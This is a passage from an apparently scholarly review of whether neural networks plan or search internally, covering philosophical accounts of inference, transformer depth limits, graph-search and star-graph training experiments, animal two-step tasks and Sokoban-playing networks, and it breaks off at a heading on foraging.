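The argument depends most on the fifth step. Block says that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers had already thought of that pun for that exact conversation and put it on the list. Block compares the machine with a two-way radio, which also gives out sensible replies that someone else thought up, though the person at the other end of the radio hears the question first, whereas the programmers did all their thinking before the conversation began. He also imagines a man who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Once we know his method, we stop treating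 the games as evidence of his skill at chess.

An obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block uses an estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical twenty-word sentences, and supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. An hour's conversation might contain a hundred such sentences, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible strings, far more than the number of particles in the universe.

Block replies that the argument only requires the machine to be logically possible. The supposition is a claim about what intelligence is, so a coherent counterexample refutes it even if no one can build the machine. He adds that storage may be less limited than the objection implies, because if matter were infinitely divisible in some part of the universe, a small volume could hold a list of any length. Programmers could also shrink the task by using a restricted vocabulary and a few conversational tricks,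 since the machine only has to do as well as an ordinary, easily bored person. But he grants that these savings only postpone the combinatorial explosion, because the machine is meant to replace intelligence with memory.

A defender of the definition might then amend it to require that a system reply sensibly without its search growing exponentially with the length of the task. Block answers that the defender has then conceded Block's point, because the amendment sets a condition on what happens inside the system.

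As an argument about definitions, this holds for deliberation even if it fails for intelligence, because a complete table of puzzle answers would match the comparing program on every input without comparing anything. The physical objection, which concerns the table's size, matters for a different question, namely what a trained network is likely to be doing. For that question, size is strong evidence against a lookup table, as it was for the network trained on ChessBench, but many compact procedures remain possible, including tracing back and large collections of rules about patterns.

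Block claims only that at least one kind of processing can't produce intelligent behaviour. He imagines Martians who behave as we do but process information quite differently, and he thinks denying their intelligence would be chauvinism. A network that never compares candidates might therefore still be intelligent in his sense.

### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

Philosophers who write about reasoning usually focus on inference, the step from some beliefs to another. The difficulty is distinguishing inference from cases where one belief merely causes another. A nervous passenger who reads that a plane has landed safely may come to believe that hers will crash. The first belief caused the second, but she didn't infer it.

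Paul Boghossian proposed what is known as the Taking Condition in *What Is Inference?* (2014). As Smithies quotes it in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, a thinker who infers must take the premises to support the conclusion and draw the conclusion because of that fact. The passenger doesn't meet this condition because she doesn't think that one safe landing supports her fear.

The philosopher John Broome describes reasoning as following a rule. Someone who believes that it is raining, and that if it is raining the match is off, applies a rule to the contents of those beliefs and comes to believe that the match is off. For Broome, following the rule consists in being disposed to move from beliefs of that form to the conclusion, with the move seeming right to the reasoner.

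Both ideas face a regress, which goes back to a dialogue Lewis Carroll published in 1895. Suppose that taking the premises to support the conclusion is itself a belief. A reasoner who starts with two premises then has three beliefs, and to infer anything from them she must take all three to support the conclusion, which adds a fourth, and so on without end. Rules lead to the same regress, because to apply a general rule, a reasoner apparently has to recognise that the present case falls under it, and that recognition looks like another inference, which would need its own rule. Broome's appeal to dispositions is meant to stop the regress, because a disposition can operate without any prior step of reasoning.

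Another response is to say that the rule operates below the level of the person, in the brain. Wright (2012) reports that Boghossian rejects this response in the case of "person-level reasoning", by which he means a mental action whose performer knows, or can come to know, why she moves from some beliefs to others. Wright agrees that the Taking Condition rules out this response, and concludes that philosophers should drop the condition. Smithies would also drop it, arguing that it can't plausibly explain all the knowledge we ordinarily think we gain by inference.

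Hlobil, in *Against Boghossian, Wright, and Broome on Inference*, finds all three accounts unsatisfactory and argues that a good account must explain a version of Moore's paradox for inference. G. E. Moore pointed out that it is odd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." It is similarly odd to say "It is raining, so the match is off, but the rain is no reason to think so." This suggests that inferring commits a person to some view about whether the premise supports the conclusion, even if that view isn't a further belief.

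Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Inferential Transitions*, give the account most useful to an experimenter. On their account, inference is at its core a transition between mental representations, guided by rules built into the architecture of the cognitive system. The system can follow a built-in rule without first believing it, which avoids the regress. They argue that such transitions are enough for an implicit form of taking. Their account applies to discursive representations, roughly those structured like sentences, and it is an open question whether a network's activations have that structure.

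Researchers can use probes and interventions to test for reasoning in this functional sense. They can check whether a network represents intermediate results, whether later results depend on earlier ones, and whether the network's answer changes when they alter the predicted result of a rival candidate. Deliberation is one kind of reasoning in this sense, and tracing back is another, because each of its steps depends on the one before. Neither probes nor interventions would show that the network takes its premises to support its conclusion in Boghossian's sense, which requires a thinker who is, or could become, aware of why she draws the conclusion. A language model's use of "therefore" doesn't show this either, since the word may appear whether or not the sentences before it influenced the answer.

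## Whether one pass can hold a search, and whether training finds it

A network can deliberate over candidate solutions in one forward pass only if its layers have enough capacity to compare them, and it will do so only if training finds weights that make the comparison. Theorists can sometimes prove what one pass can compute. Researchers mostly have to run experiments to learn what training finds, and in these experiments networks often fail to learn procedures that they have more than enough layers to run.

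### What a fixed number of layers rules out

A short argument suggests that searching in one pass must fail sooner or later.

1. A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a fixed number of steps that depend on one another.
2. Some problems, including searches through a graph, need more dependent steps as they grow.
3. For every network, there are therefore search problems too large for it to solve in one pass.

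The first premise holds for ordinary transformers, although each layer can do many calculations in parallel. The second is harder to establish, because some tasks that seem to require sequential steps might be doable in parallel. The theorists William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal compared transformers with circuits of simple logic gates. They assumed that the number of layers stays fixed as the input grows, and that the number of digits in each activation grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. Under these assumptions, a circuit of fixed depth and manageable size can compute anything the transformer can. Most theorists believe such circuits can't decide whether a path connects two nodes in an arbitrary graph, but nobody has proved it, so the second premise rests partly on a conjecture.

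Writing weakens the first premise, since the model runs another pass for each new piece of text. Feng and colleagues showed that a transformer of constant size can solve arithmetic expressions and systems of linear equations by writing out the steps. If fixed-depth circuits are as limited as theorists believe, a fixed-depth transformer that has to answer at once must become enormous as these problems get longer. Li and colleagues showed that with T written steps, a fixed-depth transformer can compute anything that a circuit of T gates can, provided its width grows with the logarithm of the input's length. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a transformer with enough written steps can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Saparov and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* that this result doesn't show that anyone could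 train a transformer to do it.

In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, Ma and Sojoudi (2026) prove a limit without relying on a conjecture, but only for networks with one layer. The network reads a list of edges, followed by the name of a node that starts exactly one of them, and must name the node at that edge's other end. The two ends of an edge occupy separate positions in the text, and a transformer moves information between positions by attention, which takes weighted sums over them. With one layer, the network can't first find the right edge and then read its other end, so the sums that reach the last position have to carry information about every edge. The space they need therefore grows with the number of edges, which in a dense graph grows with the square of the number of nodes.

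With a second layer, the space needed grows only slightly faster than the number of nodes. The first layer copies each edge's start into the position of its end, and the second looks up the right pair. Two layers are also enough for the model to write out a depth-first search, one node per pass, following one branch until it ends and then going back to try another.

The general argument is sound if the conjecture behind it is true, but its conclusion is weak because it only concerns problems that grow without limit. Any particular network might still search every graph up to some size, which depends on how far a search can get with each layer.

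### Doubling the distance at every layer

In an arm of eight edges, with nodes numbered from 0 at the start to 8 at the goal, a procedure that follows one edge per layer needs eight layers to get from one end to the other.

A network can do better by working on all the nodes at once. It begins by storing, for each node, a pointer to the next node, which it can read from the list of edges. In each round, it replaces every node's pointer with the pointer of the node it points to. Node 0 first points to 1 and node 1 points to 2, so after one round node 0 points to 2. By then, node 2 points to 4, node 4 to 6 and node 6 to 8. After the second round, node 0 points to 4 and node 4 points to 8, so after the third, node 0 points to 8.

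Three rounds therefore cover eight edges, and ten rounds would cover 1,024. The network does more total work because it updates every node in every round, but it makes these updates in parallel. In a graph with branches, where one pointer per node isn't enough, the network can store the set of nodes reachable from each node and merge these sets in the same way.

For any *k* of three or more, Ma and Sojoudi build a transformer of this type with *k* layers that can check which branches lead to the goal within 1 + 2^(*k*−3) edges. Three layers reach two edges, five reach five, and six reach nine. An arm of eight edges thus takes six layers, instead of the three that doubling alone would need, because the network has to assemble the edges and each node's neighbours before the doubling starts.

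Frydenlund reached a similar conclusion for Bachmann and Nagarajan's star-shaped graphs in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models* (2024). He wrote programs in RASP, a programming language in which every valid program corresponds to some transformer. Three of his programs follow the arms one edge at a time, so the number of layers they need grows in proportion to the arms' length, while a fourth uses doubling. He also wrote one for the kind of transformer used in most language models, in which each position can receive information only from earlier positions. This program is more complicated because it needs different rules depending on whether the next edge of an arm comes earlier or later in the shuffled list.

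### Training problems that make a search learnable

Saparov and colleagues tested whether training finds the parallel method. They gave small transformers a list of one-way edges, a start and a goal, and trained them only to predict the next node on a path to the goal. They measured difficulty by look-ahead, roughly the number of steps the network has to search before it can tell the right branch from the others.

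The results depended heavily on the training graphs. In graphs generated at random, the goal was usually only one or two steps away, and harder problems were exponentially rarer. A network trained on these graphs did badly when it had to look further, even at distances that had occurred in training. The researchers then built a balanced set in which every distance was equally common and simple rules of thumb didn't work. A six-layer network trained on 883 million examples, with up to 41 nodes each, solved almost all new problems of every type they tried. A network trained on distances up to 12 could also handle 13 and 14, but nothing beyond that.

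To find out how the network did this, they changed its attention weights one at a time and noted which changes lowered the score of its answer. They then altered the input to see what information each important attention step depended on. They found the merging of reachable sets described above in almost all of the problems they examined, but the same analysis found no such pattern in an untrained network. The sets often grew by less than a factor of two, because the network had more layers than the training problems required and could solve them without making every merge as large as possible. This explains why it didn't generalise much beyond 12 steps.

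A network that stores the set of nodes reachable from each possible first step, then picks the step whose set contains the goal, comes close to deliberating over first steps. The analysis doesn't establish whether these networks did that. Saparov and colleagues counted a problem as explained if an unbroken series of merges carried information from every node on the path between start and goal to the output. They didn't alter the sets for rejected first steps to see whether the answer changed. They also note that a network could run the same method backwards, storing for each node the nodes that can reach it, and in that case it might never evaluate the alternatives.

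For each graph size, Saparov and colleagues trained 14 copies of an eight-layer network from different random starting weights, and the share that learned the task fell towards zero as the graphs grew. On graphs of up to 31 nodes, larger networks reached an early plateau sooner but did not consistently need fewer examples to get past it. Networks that could write out a depth-first search also struggled with larger graphs, although three layers were enough for that task at every size tested. These failures are hard to attribute to a lack of layers, and they suggest that training has trouble finding the procedure. The researchers allow that much larger models or a different training method might do better.

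### Why the first node becomes unlearnable

Bachmann and Nagarajan's star graphs isolate this problem of discovery. One example is the original three-arm puzzle with another node at the end of each arm (G after D, H after E and I after F) and H as the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan asked for the whole path, here S, B, E, H, and trained their networks by teacher-forcing, the standard method for language models. Teacher-forcing supplies the correct preceding nodes whenever a network has to predict a node, even if the network would have got them wrong.

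This makes most of the path easy to predict. When the network predicts E, it already has the graph, S and B. Only one edge leads out of B, so the network can look up that edge without using the goal. It can find H from E the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan named this shortcut after Clever Hans, and it works for every node on the path except the first.

The network receives only S when it predicts B, and three edges lead out of S. If it guesses evenly among them, the penalty is ln 3, or about 1.10. Once it has learned the shortcut, the penalties for E and H are close to zero, so almost all further changes to the weights come from the penalty for B. The network can reduce that penalty by tracing back from H, but only if every lookup is correct. After one wrong lookup, the trace ends at an unrelated node and the answer is no better than a guess. Suppose an arm needs four lookups, and training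 has to choose each from ten possible operations. Only one of the 10,000 combinations lowers the penalty. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the number of combinations to try grows exponentially with the number of lookups.

The researchers trained a small transformer, a pretrained GPT-2 and Mamba, a network with a different architecture, on up to 200,000 graphs. The networks reproduced the training paths perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape they picked the right arm about as often as chance, half the time with two arms and a fifth of the time with five. When given a randomly chosen first node, the networks nearly always followed that arm to its end, whether or not it led to the goal, as expected if they had learned the shortcut.

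In another version of the training, Bachmann and Nagarajan replaced the supplied nodes with identical placeholders, so the network had to work out E and H from the graph and the goal alone. For most graphs this was so hard that the network couldn't even fit the training data. But on some of the easier ones it learned the entire path, including the first node. It learned the later nodes before the earlier ones, probably because the node before the goal takes only one lookup and each earlier node takes one more. When the researchers instead asked for the path in reverse, starting at the goal, even small networks trained from scratch succeeded.

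*How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) describes a related method that trains a network to predict two nodes ahead instead of one. When trained this way on the simplest star graph, a two-layer network traced the path back from the goal. An eight-layer network showed the same attention pattern on graphs with five arms.

These successful methods all use the later nodes of the path as training targets. In this task, those nodes are part of the answer, but they are also the intermediate results of tracing back from the goal. Their success is therefore weak evidence about training on answers that leave out the steps, such as a single best move.

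### Smaller versions of the same problem

Frydenlund tested the purest version of answer-only training by making the first node the only target, which also removed the shortcut. He trained eleven networks for each number of arms from two to five, and none learned the task. The shortcut therefore does harm by letting the network predict the later nodes without learning to trace back, which those targets could have taught it.

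Hu, Ahn and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Belief State Transformer* why a single target gives so little to learn from. They prove that once a network has perfected the shortcut, learning the right path is at least as hard as learning parity, which is whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. Suppose a graph has two arms, drawn side by side, that either run straight or cross at each level. If they cross an odd number of times, the goal on the left belongs to the arm that began on the right. Someone who knows every crossing but one still can't tell which arm to choose. Partial progress therefore earns no reward when training makes small changes to the weights, and researchers conjecture that the effort of learning parity grows exponentially with the length of the string.

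Hu and colleagues avoid this problem by adding a second network that reads the end of a sequence backwards. They train the two networks together to predict both the next node after any beginning and the previous node before any ending, so the first network has to store information about the rest of the path. After training, the first network solved graphs with two or five arms, and graphs with two arms and paths of twenty nodes, when the goal was the only part of the path's ending it received. Their ordinary transformer did no better than chance on the same graphs.

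Exponential growth in difficulty matters less when the chain is short. Xu and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer to predict only the first node and found that it could learn arms of three nodes, but not four. Bachmann and Nagarajan's networks had likewise failed on graphs with arms of four or more nodes. Adding layers or attention heads didn't raise the limit. Language models did a little better. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five nodes after further training, and GPT-5.4 reached seven from examples in its prompt, with its written reasoning turned off. These figures are generous, because Xu and colleagues counted an arm length as solved if accuracy was reliably above chance for at least one number of arms.

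The study's most informative result is that language models trained on arms of five nodes could solve problems with arms of six, seven and eight, while models trained on those longer arms never did better than guessing. The models had enough layers for eight steps, but training on eight-step problems still didn't find the method. When the models trained on five nodes failed on longer arms, they had usually identified the correct arm but stopped tracing it before they reached its first node.

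Xu and colleagues use this difference to explain why Saparov and colleagues' networks could look ahead at least 15 steps. Their training set mixed short and long searches, so a network could learn a one-step lookup, then extend it to two steps, and so on. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, found that the same principle makes star graphs learnable with ordinary teacher-forcing. Varying the length of the arms during training worked. So did keeping the length fixed but sometimes naming a node partway along the arm as the goal, which creates a shorter version of the problem. Training on branching trees also helped networks solve star graphs afterwards, whereas training on star graphs themselves did not. None of his methods worked reliably as the graphs grew.

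In another of Frydenlund's experiments, the network had to list the first node of every arm together with the node at its end before giving the path, which requires no choice between arms. The networks learned to list the first nodes in the right order but usually couldn't match them with the right ends, and only 4 of 80 runs solved the task. Frydenlund concludes that the difficulty lies in reconstructing an arm from its shuffled edges and has little to do with planning. The star-graph failures are thus good evidence that answer-only training struggles to discover long chains of dependent steps. They are much weaker evidence about whether it can discover how to compare candidates, because a network has to be able to follow the arms before it can compare them.

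### A graph stored in the weights

Putting the graph into the weights instead of the prompt changes the result completely. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2026) trained each network on a single very large star graph. Some training examples named a node and asked for one of its neighbours, until the network had memorised every edge. Others named the end of an arm and asked only for the arm's first node. This second type covered three quarters of the arms, and the rest were kept for testing.

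The networks succeeded where the exponential argument predicts failure. On graphs with as many as 50,000 nodes, they identified the first node of an arm with up to 100% accuracy, even though the training data contained that arm only as separate edges. Some of these arms were ten steps long, and training included no shorter paths or intermediate targets.

The way the networks stored the nodes explains this. A transformer represents each node as a list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in space. In the trained networks, nodes on the same arm had moved close together. The network could therefore find the right first node by comparing the end of the arm with each candidate and choosing the nearest, which takes one step regardless of the arm's length. If the points were random, the network would have to keep the edges in a separate lookup table and follow them one after another.

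This is selection without prediction, so it doesn't count as deliberation. It is closer to amortisation, since the network connected distant nodes during training. It also shows that success on a problem designed to need many steps doesn't prove that a network carries out those steps when it answers.

### Whether training favours search

A network might also learn to search because searching is a good way to lower the training penalty. Hubinger and colleagues describe when this seems likely. Search helps with generalisation, because a system that can generate and score candidates can work out an answer to a situation it never met in training, where a stored rule may not apply. One search routine with an objective can also take up less space than separate rules for every situation, and training often favours simple solutions. Varied tasks make search more likely too, because training can make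 only a limited number of improvements to a network. If there are few kinds of problem, improving a special rule for each may lower the penalty most, but if there are thousands, improving a search that serves all of them lowers it more.

The main reason training might not find a search is the computation a search needs at answer time, which favours rules that give the answer directly. Learning a search also helps the network less when developers have already built one into the system.

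The graph experiments give some support to the argument from variety, since the networks that searched well had trained on a wide range of distances. But these were problems of varying difficulty within one task, and the variety probably helped for a different reason. Hubinger and colleagues argue that search is more useful when problems are varied. In the experiments of Xu and Frydenlund, search would have been useful even without the variety, and the easier problems helped training find it.

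Training does not reward a procedure for working on paths longer than those in the training data, so generalisation has limited influence on which procedure the network learns. This fits Saparov and colleagues' finding that a network trained on searches of up to 12 steps could handle at most 14.

The results of Noroozizadeh and colleagues complicate the argument from compression. On one small graph, a table of edges formed after two training steps, while the arrangement of nearby points took about 100. The networks moved to the second arrangement anyway, even when it was no more compact than the table. The researchers call this a puzzle and offer only a partial explanation, based on a much simpler network. If we can't yet explain why training produces one way of storing a graph rather than another, a general preference for short descriptions is a weak basis for predicting that it will produce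 a search.

In an ordinary transformer, a pass takes the same time whatever the network computes, so a search adds no time but uses layers and memory that other computations could use. Xu and colleagues found that on graphs with three or more arms, their small transformer's attention concentrated on the path between the goal and the start. This suggests that the network had learned to trace back from the goal, the method that works with the least computation. On graphs with two arms, attention was spread evenly, and the researchers suggest that the network may have followed one arm and chosen the other if the first missed the goal.

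Han, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining*, attribute the problem to how developers pretrain language models. Most text on the internet records conclusions without the reasoning that led to them, so a model that learns to predict this text can rely on correlations between words. They argue that later reinforcement learning can't easily undo this reliance. They propose training with rewards from the beginning, starting with small artificial tasks because a model that writes random words would almost never earn a reward in ordinary language.

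One experiment by Han and colleagues used Go on a 9×9 board. An agent that learned only from rewards played against agents that had first imitated expert games and then learned from rewards, with a penalty for departing from the imitated style. The reward-only agent won 66% of games when the penalty was mild and 92% when it was strict. Han and colleagues accept that both methods could reach the same policy with unlimited training and no penalty. The experiment therefore shows that staying close to imitated play can hold an agent back, but win rates can't show whether either agent reasons about its moves.

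In a second experiment, which tests answer-only training more directly, Han and colleagues gave a small language model multiple-choice questions about which vectors are perpendicular. The original model scored 89% on test questions, and reinforcement learning raised this to 93%. When they first trained the model on questions paired with answers alone, it scored 100% on the training questions after reinforcement learning but only 80% on the test questions. The model had learned to answer immediately, and it didn't go back to writing out steps during reinforcement learning. Training on answers can therefore suppress reasoning that a model would otherwise write out.

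Neither experiment shows that reasoning requires rewards from the start. The language model in the second experiment had learned to write out steps by predicting text before it received any reward. Saparov and colleagues' networks learned a parallel search from only problems and correct next nodes, without rewards or written steps. That ability is much narrower than the general reasoning Han and colleagues have in mind, but it shows that answer-only training can produce a search when the training problems lead up to it gradually.

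## Behaviour that suggests deliberation

In the graph experiments, researchers could list the procedures that would solve the task and check which one a small network had learned. That is rarely possible with an animal or with a network that plays a complicated game, so researchers usually begin by studying behaviour. They change something about a familiar problem, because strategies that gave the same answers before may now give different ones. Psychologists have used this method for decades to infer why a rat presses a lever.

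### Changing what an outcome is worth

A rat may press a lever because pressing has been rewarded before, which psychologists call habit, or because it expects a particular food and wants it, which they call goal-directed choice. The psychologists Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson distinguished the two in the early 1980s by making the food less attractive after training.

Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, describe a version with two levers, each of which delivers pellets of a different flavour. After training, the experimenters pair one flavour with illness, away from the levers. They then return the rat to the levers, which no longer deliver pellets, so the rat cannot learn from new experience to avoid one of them. A rat that associates each lever with its flavour should now prefer the lever for the other flavour. A rat with only a stored score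 for each lever should press both as before, because nothing has changed either score. The second lever helps distinguish a changed preference from a general loss of appetite, which would reduce pressing on both.

Animals tend to pass this test early in training but can fail it after extensive practice. This resembles amortisation, since a choice that once depended on the expected outcome becomes a stored response.

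Passing the test shows that the animal's choice depends on what it expects to get. It doesn't show that the animal compared the options, because a rat could think only of the left lever, expect the bad flavour and move to the right lever without evaluating it. An animal could also pass without imagining a sequence of events. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (2017) describes an agent that stores, for each action, how often it can expect to reach each later state. If an action leads to a certain food 90% of the time, and the food's worth falls from 1 to −1, the action's score falls from 0.9 to −0.9 at once. An agent that compares such scores arguably deliberates, but it looks up its predictions instead of working them out, and they become outdated if actions start to lead to different states.

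The test is also harder to use on a trained network. Developers often vary the goal during training, as in the graph puzzles, so the network has already been trained on this kind of change and may have learned a direct mapping from goals to answers.

### The two-step task

An experimenter can devalue a food only once or twice per animal. *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) introduced a task that repeats a similar test on every trial. A participant first chooses between two options, which we can call left and right. Left leads to a red screen 70% of the time and to a blue screen otherwise, while right usually leads to the blue screen. On either screen, the participant chooses again between two options and may win money. The chances of winning drift slowly between 25% and 75%, so participants have to keep learning.

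Suppose someone chooses left, lands on the blue screen against the odds, and wins. A model-free strategy in its simplest form credits the action that preceded the reward, so it makes left more likely next time. A model-based strategy credits the blue screen and works out which option usually leads there. If both screens had a value of 0.5 and the win raises blue to 0.75, the options are now worth

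left: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575

right: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675

The model-based strategy therefore switches to right. This is deliberation, since the strategy predicts where each option leads and compares the results. The table shows which first choice becomes more likely after each type of trial.

| Previous trial | Model-free strategy | Model-based strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Usual screen, reward | Repeat | Repeat |
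| Unusual screen, reward | Repeat | Switch |
| Usual screen, no reward | Switch | Switch |
| Unusual screen, no reward | Switch | Repeat |

Daw and colleagues tested 17 people on 201 trials each. The participants' choices fitted a mixture of the two strategies, with median weights of 61% model-free and 39% model-based. Ten of the 17 reliably showed the model-based pattern, and seven of those also showed the model-free effect of reward. The experimenters had helped participants by telling them that each first option led mainly to one of the screens, though not which one.

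### A network with the model-based pattern

In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, Wang and Kurth-Nelson (2018) trained a recurrent network, which carries activations from one step to the next, on a version of this task. They used a model-free method and many episodes in which the chances of reward varied. At each step the network received the current screen, its previous action and its previous reward. It had no separate world model and was not explicitly trained to predict the next screen.

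They then froze the network's weights and tested it. A network with frozen weights can still adapt, because its activations can store what has happened so far. On a simpler task with two options of unknown value, for example, the frozen network tried both and gradually settled on the better one. On the two-step task, it tended to switch after a reward on the unusual screen, as a model-based strategy would. The gap between the reward it expected and the reward it got also closely followed the predictions of a model-based algorithm (r² = 0.89) and had almost no relation to those of a model-free one.

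This is good evidence that model-free training can produce a network whose choices reflect the structure of a task. It does not establish that the network predicted the consequences of each option, because Akam and colleagues had already shown that much simpler strategies can produce the same choices.

### Habits that look like planning

In simulations of the original task by Akam and colleagues, the model-based strategy was rewarded on 55.7% of trials and the simple model-free one on 55.8%, so planning brought no benefit. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (2016) reports the same lack of benefit. Animals are unlikely to use a demanding strategy that brings no extra reward, so Akam and colleagues studied a simplified version in which the first choice leads to its usual screen 80% of the time and there is no second choice. One screen gives a reward on 80% of visits and the other on 20%,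 and these rates swap every 50 trials. In this version, the model-based strategy was rewarded on 64.9% of trials and the model-free one on 59.4%.

The change created a new problem because even the plain model-free agent now seemed to take account of which screen was usual. An agent with a strong preference has usually found the better option, which more often produces a reward on its usual screen or no reward on the unusual one. The agent then repeats its choice because its preference was already strong, regardless of what happened on the last trial. A statistical correction for whether the previous choice was the better one removes this effect.

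No such correction removes the next strategy, which Akam and colleagues call reward-as-cue. The agent chooses left after a reward on red or no reward on blue, and right after a reward on blue or no reward on red. These four fixed responses reproduce the model-based column of the table exactly, but the agent never predicts where an option will lead. Model-free learning can produce them, and they earn more reward than the simpler model-free strategies, so training for reward would favour them.

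This strategy imitates a model-based agent imperfectly because it uses only the last trial. A model-based agent's estimates also depend on earlier trials, whose influence fades over time. Wang and Kurth-Nelson looked for this longer influence and found it in their network, as other researchers had in rats. They write that the pattern in the rats rules out an alternative model-free mechanism.

A more refined habit passes that check too. Akam and colleagues describe a latent-state agent, which keeps an estimate of which screen is currently the good one. If it starts with both screens equally likely to be good, a reward on blue raises the probability that blue is good to 0.8, because a reward is four times as likely on the good screen. If its next visit to blue is unrewarded, the probability returns to about 0.5. The agent chooses by a fixed rule, going right if blue is probably good and left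 otherwise. Its choices look very similar to a model-based agent's, even when researchers examine many past trials, and it is rewarded about as often. Akam and colleagues could tell the two apart by fitting models of both to simulated data, but they had ten sessions of 10,000 trials for each agent, far more than real experiments have.

Akam and colleagues call the latent-state agent's estimate a form of world model, but the agent doesn't deliberate, because it goes from the estimate to an action without predicting the result of either option. Akam and colleagues think such habits are unlikely to explain most of the human results, since people do only about 200 trials and know how the task works. The habits are more plausible in extensively trained animals, and a network typically trains for much longer than any animal.

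Ji-An and Mattar (2022), in *What do meta-reinforcement learning networks learn in two-stage decision-making?*, tested this possibility by training recurrent networks on the task and comparing their choices with each strategy. The model-based and latent-state families both fitted well overall, but only the latent-state model correctly predicted the networks' choice probabilities from trial to trial. With more training, the networks' activations resembled the latent-state strategy more closely. The report is a conference abstract about the researchers' own networks, so it doesn't settle what the earlier network had learned. But it makes deliberation the less likely explanation, because the same kind of training is now known to produce a habit that leads to the same choices.

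One remedy is to change where the options lead as well as what the screens are worth. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* (2021) describes a two-step task in which the usual and unusual transitions occasionally swap. After a swap, a reward on the blue screen is no longer a reason to choose right, because right may now lead mostly to red. An agent that keeps track of the transitions can adjust easily. A fixed rule could still work, but it would have to combine estimates of which screen is good and which option leads there. Akam and colleagues note that this makes the rule much more complicated, which should make a rat less likely to learn it. The safeguard is weaker for a network that trains on millions of swaps.

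### Sokoban and three signs of planning

Sokoban is a much larger problem than the two-step task, which has only two first choices and ends soon after. The player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid but can't pull them, so a single push into a corner can make a level impossible to solve.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a recurrent network on this game by reinforcement learning. The network runs its three layers three times before every move, so each move can depend on nine layers of sequential computation. It also keeps its activations between moves, so it can continue earlier computation. The layers preserve the layout of the grid, with a set of activations for each square. The reward depends only on what happens in the game, mainly placing boxes and finishing levels, and not on how the network chose its moves.

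Guez and colleagues defined planning by behaviour. They expected a planning system to do well across a huge range of new situations, learn from relatively little data, and benefit from extra computing time.

The network solved 99% of new levels at the easiest of three difficulties. Networks with a built-in structure for planning solved 84% or less. But a large network without recurrence solved 96%, so a high score on new levels is weak evidence of planning. On the hardest levels, a larger version of the recurrent network solved 80% in less than 48 minutes. A programmed tree search guided by a small network solved 94%, but took ten hours.

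To test learning from little data, Guez and colleagues trained networks on 10,000 levels instead of the usual 900,000. The main network's success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on training levels, while the gap for a smaller version, with one layer run once per move, was 33.5 points. They also tested both networks on levels with seven boxes, after training them on levels with four. The main network's success rate fell by 3.5 points and the smaller one's by 18.5.

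These results rule out memorising whole levels. But a good set of local rules, such as "don't push a box into a corner unless the corner is a target", would also produce them, because such rules apply to any number of boxes. The network's design encourages rules like this, since it applies the same weights at every square. When Guez and colleagues trained the two networks to imitate an expert's moves instead, the larger one again generalised better, so its advantage may come from its size and design whether or not it plans.

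### Time to think before the first move

Giving the networks extra time is a more informative test. Guez and colleagues prevented trained networks from moving for up to ten steps at the start of each level. The networks received the same picture at every step and could only continue computing. They then solved about 5% more levels of medium difficulty. A simpler recurrent network that didn't preserve the layout of the grid showed no improvement.

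Taufeeque and colleagues repeated the test on a network of the same design that they had trained. Six extra steps raised the solve rate by 4.7%, though the rate fell slightly with more than 16. The gain was larger on levels with long solutions. On levels that the network solved only with the extra steps, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it ran without them. This suggests that it was taking an easy reward before computing whether the rest of the level could still be solved.

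A stored table can't pass this test, because looking up the same entry twice gives the same answer, and neither can a rule that the network completes in one pass. But a network could pass without comparing candidates. Extra steps would help a network that traces back from the goal, since each step could extend the trace, or one that drafts a single plan and repairs it. Some of the gain might also come from reading the board, because each layer mostly combines information from nearby squares, though the design includes a shortcut that spreads information across the grid faster.

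Another result counts against a conventional search. A*, a standard search algorithm, examines far more positions on some levels than on others. If the network searched in a similar way, it should need more time on the levels where A* examines more positions. Taufeeque and colleagues found no such correlation. They accept that the network might still search but use a different method to estimate which positions are promising.

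### Opening moves that lead nowhere

The network also sometimes walks in a circle back to where it started without touching a box, even though it loses 0.1 points with every step. Taufeeque and colleagues found 13,702 of these loops on levels of medium difficulty, and most of the loops began within the first five moves. They proposed that the loops give the network time to compute before it makes a push it can't undo.

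They tested this by giving the network extra time without the loops. When they made it wait for six steps at the start, about 75% of the early loops disappeared. In another test, they held the network still just as it was about to begin a loop, for as many steps as the loop would have taken. In at least 60% of levels, it then made the same moves as it would have made after the loop, for at least the next 30 steps, so the walking itself was mostly unnecessary.

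In a separate experiment, the network was retrained with the option to stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller this penalty was, the more often the network stood still during its loops, while the total number of steps that made no progress stayed roughly constant. If the loops were just navigation mistakes, a smaller penalty for standing still should not have led the network to wait instead.

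The rewards explain how such a habit could develop. Finishing a level earns 10 points, so a loop of four steps, which loses 0.4 points, raises the expected score if it increases the chance of finishing by more than four percentage points. Training reinforces whatever tends to precede a high score, so the network needn't represent that it is short of time. The loops are good evidence that the network uses its early steps for computation that affects later moves, but neither the loops nor the forced waiting shows what it computes.

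### Foraging

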